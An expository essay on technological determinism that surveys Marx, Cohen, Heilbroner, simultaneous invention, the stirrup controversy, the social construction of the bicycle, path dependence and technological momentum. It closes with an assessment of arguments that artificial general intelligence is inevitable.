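# Technological determinism and the claim that AGI is inevitable

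## What technological determinism claims and the main arguments for it

Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops along its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars usually trace the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), though the idea is older, and most discussions start from a sentence by Karl Marx. Most historians of technology now reject the thesis. It is much more widely accepted in politics and business, where people often say that a new machine is coming whether anyone likes it or not.

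Technological determinism makes two claims. The first is that each invention leads to the next by a technical logic, and no inventor, government or public chooses the route. The second is that once a machine is in use, people's work, institutions and beliefs change to fit it. A person can hold either claim without the other, and an argument for one supports the other only if a further argument connects them. Someone might think that the steam engine was bound to come around the eighteenth century, but that a different Britain could have used it quite differently. Someone else might think that a city is free to choose between motorways and trams, but that its residents will then live with the choice for a century.

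Determinists also differ in how much they claim. The essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith and Leo Marx, 1994) distinguishes hard from soft determinism. Hard determinists hold that technology by itself determines social outcomes, while soft determinists hold that it is one strong cause among others and works through economic and political conditions. The soft version is far easier to defend, but its weakest forms come close to the truism that technology affects society.

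In the same book, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that writers were using one term for three ideas. On a "normative" account, technology looks autonomous because people have let efficiency and productivity displace their political and ethical standards. On an "unintended consequences" account, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or controls. A "nomological" account makes the much stronger claim that, given the state of technology and the laws of nature, society can develop in only one way, whatever people want. Bimber thought that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism. A society that puts efficiency first could in principle adopt another standard, and an effect can be unforeseen without being inevitable.

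The determinist claim with the highest stakes today concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. "AGI is inevitable" can mean at least four things:

- the arrival claim: someone will build AGI some day;
- the timing claim: nobody can delay it by much;
- the form claim: nobody can choose its design;
- the effects claim: nobody can alter what it does to society.

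The arrival claim could be true and the other three false. AGI might come eighty years later than it would have without regulation, in a design that legislators influenced, and with effects that differ from country to country. Evidence that AGI is possible and that many people want it bears on the arrival claim but has little relevance to the other three. What people believe about these claims also matters, whether or not the claims are true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and this "has real consequences".

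### Marx, and Cohen's reconstruction

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord", while the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that when people acquire new productive forces, they change how they produce, which changes how they earn a living and, with it, all their social relations.

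The preface to Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) turns this into a general theory. People enter into relations of production (roughly, who owns what and who works for whom) that do not depend on their will and that suit the current stage of the productive forces. These relations make up the economic structure on which law and politics rest. For a time the relations help the productive forces to grow. Later they become "fetters" on that growth, and an era of social revolution begins. Marx adds that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

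That sounds like determinism, but many readers deny that Marx was a determinist, and his own texts give them evidence. In the paragraph about the two mills, he insists that men produce their social relations just as they produce linen, and a few pages later he describes them as "both the authors and the actors of their own drama". The history later in the same chapter is stronger evidence. Marx argues there that the workshop came before the machine. The workshop's preconditions were the capital that merchants built up after the discovery of America, wider markets, the retainers whom feudal lords had dismissed, and the peasants whom landowners had pushed out to make pasture. He dates machinery in the proper sense only from the end of the eighteenth century. In this account, capitalists existed before the steam-mill and had a use for it. In 1881 Marx also told the Russian revolutionary Vera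 Zasulich that his account of how capitalism arose covered only Western Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every society must pass through the same stages.

The most careful attempt to make the 1859 preface work came from the philosopher G. A. Cohen in *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978). It was an unfashionable project. As Levine and Wright, in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, observed, the liveliest currents of Western Marxism had by then effectively dropped the preface's theory. Cohen starts from three premises about people and their situation:

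1. They are somewhat rational, so they tend to take up a means of satisfying a pressing want when they see one.
2. They live in scarcity: nature does not give them what they want without a great deal of work that they would rather not do.
3. They are intelligent enough to improve their situation, for instance by devising a better tool.

Scarcity gives people a reason to want better methods. Because people are intelligent, somebody finds one now and then, and because they are rational, they adopt it and are slow to give it up. Cohen therefore concludes that "the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history", which he calls the development thesis. Productive forces include raw materials and human labour power as well as tools and machines, so the thesis is somewhat broader than a claim about technology.

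The second step is the primacy thesis, according to which the level of the productive forces explains which relations of production a society has. Cohen argues that economic structures differ in how well they promote growth, and that the best structure for growth at one level is a poor one at another. Serfdom might suit the plough and the hand-mill, but not a factory whose owner needs to hire and dismiss workers as trade rises and falls. If the productive forces tend to grow, structures that hinder that growth will tend to be replaced by structures that do not.

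Relations of production strongly affect productive forces, as capitalism's development of machinery shows, and this seems to conflict with the claim that the forces come first. Cohen replies that the forces explain the relations functionally. Biologists explain birds' hollow bones by pointing out that they help birds fly. In the same way, Cohen argues, a society has the relations of production it has because they help its productive forces grow. This explanation relies on the relations affecting the forces, so that effect is not an objection to the theory.

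Functional explanations seem to explain a thing by its own later effects, which is impossible. Cohen avoids this by putting the explanatory weight on a conditional fact. Let E be the adoption of an economic structure and F the growth of the productive forces. The explanation has the form

(E → F) → E

or in words: if a society is such that E would bring about F, then E comes about. The fact inside the bracket already holds before anyone adopts the structure, so nothing has to precede its cause. Jon Elster, a fellow analytical Marxist, objected that such an explanation is incomplete until someone names the mechanism. Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing how it works, as naturalists did before Darwin. The reply seems right as logic. It leaves the historian wanting the mechanism all the same, and competition between societies, which the political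 scientist Allan Dafoe later made the centre of his own account, is one candidate.

The harder objection is that people in power who live off the old way of producing have a reason to block a new one, and quite possibly the means, even if everyone would gain from the change in the long run. Levine and Wright made a version of this objection, arguing that a class may have an interest in new relations of production but lack the capacity to bring them about. Individual rationality therefore doesn't necessarily produce a rational society.

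Cohen answered that nearly everybody has a stake in stable and thriving production, so a class that can deliver it attracts allies from other parts of society, while one that cannot loses confidence and support. He conceded that societies do not always do what reason recommends, but argued that the gap is not very large, because historically they have rarely exchanged better productive forces for worse ones. This is a reasonable defence of a long-run tendency, but it sets no limit on how long a ruling class can delay the development of the productive forces, and the preface's talk of fetters implies that such obstruction is normal. So even if Cohen is right, his theory supports something like the arrival claim but gives very little support to the timing claim.

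According to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), Cohen denied that Marx's theory is deterministic in a sense that rules out free will. In his account, the productive forces grow because people facing scarcity keep making similar choices.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

Cohen's premises imply that technology will improve, but not in any particular order. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, made the bolder claim that there is "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He argued that a society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence, but acknowledged that they fell short of proof. First, inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Second, technology makes no sudden leaps. Nobody experimented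 with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, technical progress has always seemed broadly predictable, so many scientists would be willing to say roughly what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or fifty years.

He saw two deeper constraints behind these signs. One is knowledge, since people can hardly build what they do not understand. The other is material competence. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but as a toy. An engine that does useful work at a reasonable cost needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century Watt and Boulton struggled to fit piston to cylinder. Making such parts requires a metalworking trade, other industries able to adapt their products, and enough accumulated capital to support this specialisation.

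The constraints are real, but they do not show that technology must advance along a single avenue. Steam power requires ironworking, for example, but a society with ironworking may never develop steam power. Prerequisites determine which inventions cannot come early, but not which of the possible ones will come at all. In a footnote on the clustering of inventions, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner reads the clusters as a sign of order, since unconnected inventions would hardly arrive in such functional groups. They could equally be a sign that the purpose is predictable but the design is not. The argument from predictability is the weakest of the three, because scientists' willingness to forecast is no measure of their accuracy, and Heilbroner cites a catalogue of failed forecasts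 in another footnote.

Heilbroner is more cautious about the second half of determinism. A given technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home at hours that suited them, whereas factory workers had to come to the engine and keep its schedule. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as the capitalist countries under different ownership, so Heilbroner thinks Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. Japan had women office workers and great newspapers with very little use of typewriters or typesetting machines, which undercuts the claim that the typewriter brought women into offices. Heilbroner settles for "soft determinism", a phrase he takes from William James. On this view, the computer will bring technicians and bureaucrats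 whether a society is capitalist or communist.

He then restricts the thesis in time and place. Some societies have invented little, and those that do invent concentrate on what is rewarded. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but took root in neither because they lacked government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild tradition. Technical change came to look "automatic" only under capitalism, because the market governed both which machines firms adopted and their effects, and because laissez-faire doctrine discouraged governments from softening those effects. Technological determinism is therefore a problem of one epoch, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which people have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary agencies to guide them. He expected the problem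 to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

The 1994 collection reprints this essay with a sequel, "Technological Determinism Revisited", in which Heilbroner explains how a machine can lead a whole society to rearrange itself, a step the first essay had left vague. His answer is economic maximising. A new machine changes costs and prices, and people who are trying to earn as much as they can respond to those changes in a fairly uniform direction. When power looms lower the price of cloth, a hand-loom weaver who has never seen one has to find other work or go hungry. This gives soft determinism a mechanism, but it also moves much of the causal power from the machine to the market. The machine has much less effect where people do not maximise, or where a law stops them from acting on the price.

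### What simultaneous invention shows

Simultaneous invention is the only evidence Heilbroner offers that researchers have tried to count. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. They include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Leverrier). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

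The evidence supports the second part of that conclusion well. If Bell had fallen ill in February 1876, the world would still have had Gray's telephone. The first part is harder to establish from a list. Some entries group discoveries made decades or centuries apart. One credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Stevinus, who lived some eighteen centuries later, and another lists Mendel in 1865 with three people who rediscovered his results in 1900. The list also doesn't give the total number of discoveries, including those made only once. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a collection of examples proves double discovery can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

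The rates of independent rediscovery that Clancy collects are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said so of their current project, which suggests about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a common database, 2.9% of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. US patent records imply a rate of about 0.02% of successful applications. Clancy then uses such rates to estimate how likely an idea would be to stay missing if its original discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is a constant *p* per year, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. For *p* between 2% and 3%, that is 54% to 67%, so a typical idea would more likely than not stay missing for two decades.

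Determinists, though, care about important inventions rather than typical ideas. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) examines about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. There was some plausible parallel effort or description in 105 cases, and more than one inventor succeeded or came close in 72. The rate was about the same for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. Potter had to make many judgement calls about independence (Thomas Hancock, for example, began work on vulcanised rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's), but errors in these are unlikely to explain such a large difference from typical ideas. Important problems attract more people, which raises *p*, the chance of invention in a given year. If *p* rises to 10%, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of technical knowledge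 is robust but the branches and twigs are not. AGI is about as clear a case as any of an invention whose importance people recognise in advance, so this evidence favours the claim that it will arrive. It gives much weaker support to the claim that its design is also fixed.

A second, more serious limit would remain even with a longer list of simultaneous inventions. Bell and Gray read the same science, worked with the same telegraph equipment, and hoped to sell to the same customers under the same patent law. Because they worked in the same society, their near-tie is no evidence about what a different society would have invented. To test the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed sequence, one would want to compare communities that worked apart.

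Clancy also describes a few rough approximations from history. The First World War cut scientists on the two sides off from each other. The share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the two groups' topics grew further apart each year of the war. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Neither separation was complete, and neither shows that the most important results differed, but they suggest that a good part of the order in the record of invention comes from inventors talking to one another.

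### Technology out of control

Another group of writers reached determinist-sounding conclusions out of alarm at what they saw around them, rather than from a theory of history. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), wrote about "technique", meaning all the rational methods that aim at the greatest efficiency in any field, from engineering to advertising and administration. Ellul argued that once calculation has identified the most efficient method, nobody really chooses any more, since every other option counts as a mistake. Lewis Mumford, the American historian and critic, traced the problem back to the state that built the pyramids, the first "megamachine", which organised tens of thousands of labourers as interchangeable parts. But Mumford thought people could still choose a different kind of technology. His 1964 essay distinguished "authoritarian"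 technics, which are powerful, centralised and unstable, from "democratic" technics, which are smaller in scale, weaker and more durable, and held that both had existed side by side since Neolithic times. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is the most analytical of these works, and its best idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, when a large agency finishes its task, its managers look for a new mission that will use its plant, staff and budget, and they lobby the politicians who are supposed to set that mission. Each step is a human decision, yet no voter asked for the outcome. In Bimber's terms this is normative determinism, which a society could in principle abandon by judging its technology by other standards, though Winner's example also shows why the people best placed to do so may have little wish to.

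## Historians' and sociologists' objections, and the positions in between

### The stirrup and feudalism

Historians have tested in detail one determinist explanation of feudalism, the arrangement in which a medieval lord granted land to a vassal in return for loyalty and military service. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup led to feudalism. In White's account, as Hemming summarizes it in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, saw in the 730s that stirrups braced a rider's feet, letting him tuck a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. To use this technique, which historians call mounted shock combat, the Franks shifted from infantry to cavalry. Warhorses were expensive to keep, so Martel granted land to men who would fight on horseback, and his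 successors spread the system over much of Europe.

Much of this argument was older than White. The German historian Heinrich Brunner had already argued that Martel seized church land to pay for cavalry, but Brunner thought that Muslim invaders from Spain had compelled Martel to do so. White found that motive inadequate and kept the rest. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan 1994) quotes White as writing that Brunner's structure still stood "save its keystone". White replaced the motive with the stirrup, which alone then had to explain why Frankish society changed when it did.

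Critics attacked both White's reasoning and his facts. In "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough" (1963), written with Rodney Hilton, Peter Sawyer objected that the stirrup made new methods "possible, not inevitable" and so could not by itself explain why anyone adopted them. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach went through White's evidence point by point and argued that Martel's armies hardly used stirrups. Evidence from graves also suggests that stirrups were rare. In *Spread*, Hemming cites the French historian Philippe Contamine's figures for the eastern Frankish lands at the end of the seventh century. Of about 700 graves that seem to hold warriors, 135 contain cavalry equipment and only 13 contain stirrups. These graves are a few decades too early to show how Martel's men rode, and later graves cannot fill the gap because the Franks were giving up the custom of burying goods with their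 dead. But the early graves do show that some Franks had stirrups a generation before the supposed revolution.

Comparisons with other armies weakened the argument more. The Byzantines used stirrups from about 600 and kept armoured cavalry without developing feudalism. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups and still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066. Sloan points out that other peoples had fielded heavily armoured cavalry without stirrups long before 700. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns, and the historian and rider Ann Hyland tried it on her own horse. Their work showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance and stay in the saddle without stirrups. In a 2016 experiment, Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell found that stirrups added less than 30% to the force of a blow, while the war saddles and lance rests of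 the fifteenth century doubled its energy.

White had qualified his claim, writing that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". The historian Alex Roland argued in 2003 that critics had overlooked such qualifications, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016) agrees, though it still judges the book wrong. The remark is a fair answer to Sawyer, but it does not address the saddle tests, which suggest that what White credited to the stirrup was already possible before it arrived.

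The failure of the stirrup explanation does not refute determinism in general, but its persistence is a reason to be wary of similar explanations. Hemming shows that an undergraduate textbook that reached its twelfth edition in 2021 still attributes cavalry, professional knights and vassalage to the stirrup.

### How the bicycle got its shape

If a device only makes things possible, something else must determine which possibility people take up. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed a way to study how that happens. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science, that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Applied to technology, this means historians cannot explain a machine's success by saying it worked better, because people were still arguing over what "better" meant. The resulting view, social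 constructivism, holds that the groups who build, use and contest a technology determine its form and success, and that technical merit alone does not.

The method starts from relevant social groups, whose members see the same meaning in a device. Athletic young men liked the speed and danger of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, while women and older men saw a machine that was likely to throw them. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. Each group gives engineers a different problem to solve, and the solutions lead to different bicycles. The dispute ends when the groups come to see their problems as solved, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. Manufacturers sometimes try to bring this about by claiming that a problem is solved. The makers of the "Facile" bicycle advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position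 were dangerous.

The air tyre reached closure in a different way. John Boyd Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which was of some use to riders of low-wheeled bicycles, but sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. Most engineers considered the tyre a monstrosity, and messenger boys laughed at it in the street. When someone mounted air tyres on a racing bicycle, the crowd jeered until it outpaced all its rivals. Soon no serious racer would ride anything else. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, rather than as a cure for vibration. According to Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, it was nineteen years before people took for granted that a bicycle has low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

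A determinist can reply that the air tyre won because it was faster. Pinch and Bijker answer that speed on a track need not have been the test, just as lap times are not the test of a family car. Both points are right. People chose the standard, and the physics of rubber and air then strongly influenced which tyre met it. The case therefore counts against the idea that technical merit selects a design before anyone has decided what the design is for, but it does not show that any tyre could have won.

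Langdon Winner, whose *Autonomous Technology* had described people adjusting their ends to their means, thought the constructivists had made the subject trivial. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner (1993) complained of their "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He said they explained how a device came to prevail but not how it then changed people's lives. He also objected to how they chose which groups to study. A researcher who looks for the people taking part in a controversy will miss those whom the powerful kept out of it and the issues that nobody was able to raise. The constructivists can answer that researchers are free to add more groups, and Pinch and Bijker had themselves called studies of the wider social setting an integral part of their programme. But they admitted that few such studies existed, and the method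 offers no guidance on where to look for people who left no trace in the dispute.

The French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who developed actor-network theory in the 1980s, reject both sides because each separates the technical from the social and uses one to explain the other. They instead trace how people and devices produce an outcome together. Latour gives the example of an automatic door-closer that keeps out small children, frail people and anyone with full hands. Whom it keeps out depends on what else is connected to it.

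### Path dependence

Economists reached a related objection through the idea of path dependence. A process is path dependent when early and possibly accidental events decide which of several possible outcomes becomes fixed. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David discussed in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985). In David's account, Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the keys in the early 1870s so that the typebars would jam less often. Better engineering later removed the problem, but by then typists were learning QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices were buying those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. US Navy tests during the Second World War suggested that the higher speed of retrained typists would repay the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work,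 but hardly anyone switched.

An urn shows how this can happen even if neither option is better. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is an even bet, but if it is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. Any particular sequence of *n* draws that includes *k* reds has probability

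*k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. Before the drawing starts, then, every final share of red is as likely as every other.

Yet in any single run the share settles down. After 1,000 draws the urn holds 1,002 balls, and the next draw can change the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The first draw matters much more. If it is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. Someone who saw only a steady 80% red might well assume that red balls were better, when the share was the result of chance in the early draws. Real markets can become even more lopsided. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that if the leading option attracts more than its proportional share of new users, it can take nearly the whole market.

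In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the keyboard evidence and found it poor. Dvorak was a naval officer at the time of the Navy tests and seems to have been involved in them, and the tests did not make a fair comparison. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration found the opposite result. Typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 100 hours of training to regain their old speed, and when both groups then trained further, the QWERTY typists improved faster. Later ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent at most. QWERTY had also faced many rivals in its early years, including in public typing contests.

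This badly damages David's claim that the market is stuck with a much worse keyboard, but it does less harm to the idea of path dependence. If the layouts are about equally good, quality cannot explain why one of them won, and early events become a more plausible explanation. Countries did settle on different layouts, such as AZERTY in France and QWERTZ in Germany, but a determinist can reply that such small differences hardly change the world. Path dependence is a serious objection to determinism only where the options differ in ways that matter. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that nuclear power is such a case: light-water reactors came to dominate partly because the US Navy had developed them early for submarines, and engineers never gave the alternatives a comparable chance to improve.

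### Politics in machines

Someone who thinks that people choose their technologies can still hold that the choice binds them afterwards. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, described two ways a technology can be political. In some cases, several designs would do the job, and the one people choose settles a dispute or shifts power. In others, the technology requires a particular political order, or at least suits it much better than any other, whatever the details of the design. Winner's clearest example of the second kind is the atomic bomb, which a state has to keep under a strict chain of command. This view comes close to determinism, but only about particular technologies, which a society can still decline to build.

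The most famous example of a political design is the set of some 200 low overpasses on the Long Island parkways. Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s onwards, built them. Winner wrote that Moses kept them low to block buses, which would have kept poor and Black people, who were less likely to own cars, away from places such as Jones Beach. The story came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) found that Caro's evidence came down to two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who noticed decades later how low the bridges were and inferred the motive.

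Joerges argues that the bridges' height can be explained without such a motive. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would have cost much more. People without cars could also reach Long Island by rail or on ordinary roads, although Moses vetoed a branch line to Jones Beach. Joerges accepts that Moses was undemocratic and did worse things elsewhere, but concludes that the bridges controlled very little.

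In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge heights and found some support for Caro. The original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of about nine feet, roughly a foot less than those on two comparable parkways in Westchester County, north of the city. A general ban on buses cannot explain that difference. Shapiro had also told Caro that Moses expected later politicians to try to let buses in, and knew that a law is easier to change than a bridge. On this account, the low bridges were meant to keep buses out even if the ban was lifted. The measurements make the intention Caro alleged more likely but do not prove it. They also do not show that the bridges kept anyone away, rather than the ban, the cost of a car or hostility at the beach.

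Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example. He also discussed the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Although nobody had plotted against the small growers, the university's research had long served large farms, and the people who lost their livelihoods had no say in it. Winner later accused the constructivists of ignoring such consequences.

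### Momentum and the room for choice

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought determinists and constructivists each described a different stage in a technology's life. Society shapes a technical system when it is young, but the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. Hughes called this change technological momentum. It builds as firms sink money into plant, engineers acquire specialised skills, and universities, regulators and customers adapt to the system.

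One of his cases is the German chemical company BASF. Before and during the First World War, its chemists learned to combine hydrogen with nitrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for fertiliser and explosives. After the war, the company had costly plants and staff who specialised in high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other uses for them. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. Around 1930 the price of oil collapsed, and synthetic petrol could not compete. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had by then invested too much to give up easily, and in December 1933 it signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed the price of its petrol. The earlier investments had given IG Farben's managers a strong reason to want a government that would pay almost any price for fuel independence, although nothing in the chemistry required the agreement.

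Momentum differs from determinism because it grows out of human commitments and can be lost. Hughes pointed to the oil embargo of 1973, which pushed American carmakers away from the heavy cars they had built their factories around. His account also implies that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new. David Collingridge observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is also when they know least about its effects.

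The philosopher Andrew Feenberg is more hopeful about steering technology. Brey observes in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that Feenberg adopted some of the constructivists' ideas, while Winner attacked them. Feenberg accepts that several designs can usually do a given job and concludes that efficiency alone does not determine which one is adopted, which leaves room for a democratic decision. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler, whose explosions killed thousands of people in the United States between 1816 and 1852. Engineers knew how to build safer boilers, but boat owners did not want to pay for them. After Congress imposed standards in 1852, engineers treated safety as part of what made a boiler good, rather than as an extra to weigh against price. Feenberg calls such a standard a technical code, and argues that seemingly technical requirements are often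 the result of old political fights.

The boiler example shows that a legislature can change a design and that an industry can survive the change. But conditions favoured regulation, because federal law covered every steamboat on American rivers and an owner who obeyed it did not lose passengers to a foreign rival with cheaper boilers. A government that insists on a safer design may put its country at a disadvantage when competitors are beyond the reach of its law.

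### Close studies and long-run studies

The historian Thomas Misa noticed in the late 1980s that writers who find that machines drive history tend to study whole economies over long periods, while those who find choice and accident tend to study one firm or device over a few years. Heilbroner's fixed sequence runs from the hand-mill to nuclear power, whereas Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle covers less than two decades. Each side may therefore be right about its own question. Nobody could have predicted in 1885 that racing would win acceptance for the air tyre, but it is much easier to believe that industrial countries would have had some cheap personal vehicle within a few decades, one way or another.

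The choice of method also affects the answer, since researchers who study a controversy are likely to find people making choices, while those who survey successful technologies are likely to find a pattern. Accidents don't always cancel out over a longer period. An early run of heads hardly affects the long-run average of a fair coin. But if each ball drawn from an urn is returned with another of the same colour, an early run of red has a lasting effect on the proportion of red balls. So long-run studies can be right about the pattern only if something keeps pulling societies back towards the same technologies after they have made different choices. Allan Dafoe argues that competition between groups does this.

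## The arguments that AGI is inevitable

Dafoe's argument about competition depends on groups having something worth competing for. Most of the other arguments build on a simpler one, which is that AGI is possible and that people eventually build whatever is possible and useful.

### Possibility and the technology tree

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called his careful version of this idea the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He argues that a neglected capability becomes easier to reach as the rest of science advances. Researchers may find it by another route, or better instruments may make the original route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For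 example, if building AGI would cost $10 billion today and the cost halves every two years, it would cost about $10 million in twenty years. A ban would then have to restrain thousands of small companies instead of a few giant ones.

AGI fits the conjecture well, because human brains show that a physical system can have general intelligence. But Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however much effort people put in. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even if research in general continues. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so the conjecture holds only if such a ban would fail. Falling costs are a good reason to expect a ban to fail, but they don't prove that it would.

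Bostrom's conjecture also gives no date. He allows that funding can bring about one capability before another, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all. He adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that AGI will arrive but leaves its timing, form and effects open.

Bostrom's own policy advice depends on people being able to change the rate and order of invention, which he thought they could do. *Existential Risks* (2002) proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Governments might fund vaccines, for example, while delaying the spread of biological weapons. Bostrom also thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible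 technology with large commercial potential, but only in a world of many independent powers with little surveillance, and only if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. The most capable AI systems currently need advanced chip plants and enormous data centres, so they fall outside those limits. Bostrom did not call for slowing AI, however. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early, because he thought it could help with other dangers.

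Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, is less sure that anyone can deliberately change the order of inventions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that someone trying to do this has to find two viable paths and foresee where each leads. Anyone who could reliably see the next viable step could make a fortune from it, so other people are probably looking too. He gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about AGI safety developed it, but companies needed it to make their products usable, and Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have arrived two years later. He still favours investing in safety research, particularly on problems that the market will not solve in time.

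In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, treats technology as a whole, which he calls the "technium", as something like a living thing with tendencies of its own. But he counts history and society's choices among the forces that shape it, and in *The Inevitable* (2016) he wrote that telephony was inevitable but the iPhone was not. On that view, AGI might be inevitable as a kind of machine, but most of what people now argue about, such as who owns it and what it may do unsupervised, would not be.

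The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, give human choice a much smaller role. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on one another, rather than create it. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and manner, whatever anyone decides now. They cite simultaneous inventions and add a comparison that Heilbroner's evidence lacked, between societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, gridded streets, currency, the number zero, tax officials and professional armies.

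This is better evidence than the telephone, and makes it plausible that farming states with similar problems find similar solutions. But the list favours similarities. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, and they had no iron tools or ocean-going ships. Shared inventions could also have different effects. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less there, partly because Chinese writing needs thousands of characters. The comparison also ends long before computers. Only one industrial civilisation has ever existed, so nobody can check whether a second would have reached AI by the same route.

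Barnett and colleagues argue that people could hold back nuclear power because it had substitutes, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They predict failure only for attempts to forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military gains, and they accept that governments may delay even that kind of technology. This narrower claim is more believable, but it is hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which technologies qualify. Otherwise, whenever people successfully refuse a technology, defenders of the claim can say its gains were not quick or overwhelming enough.

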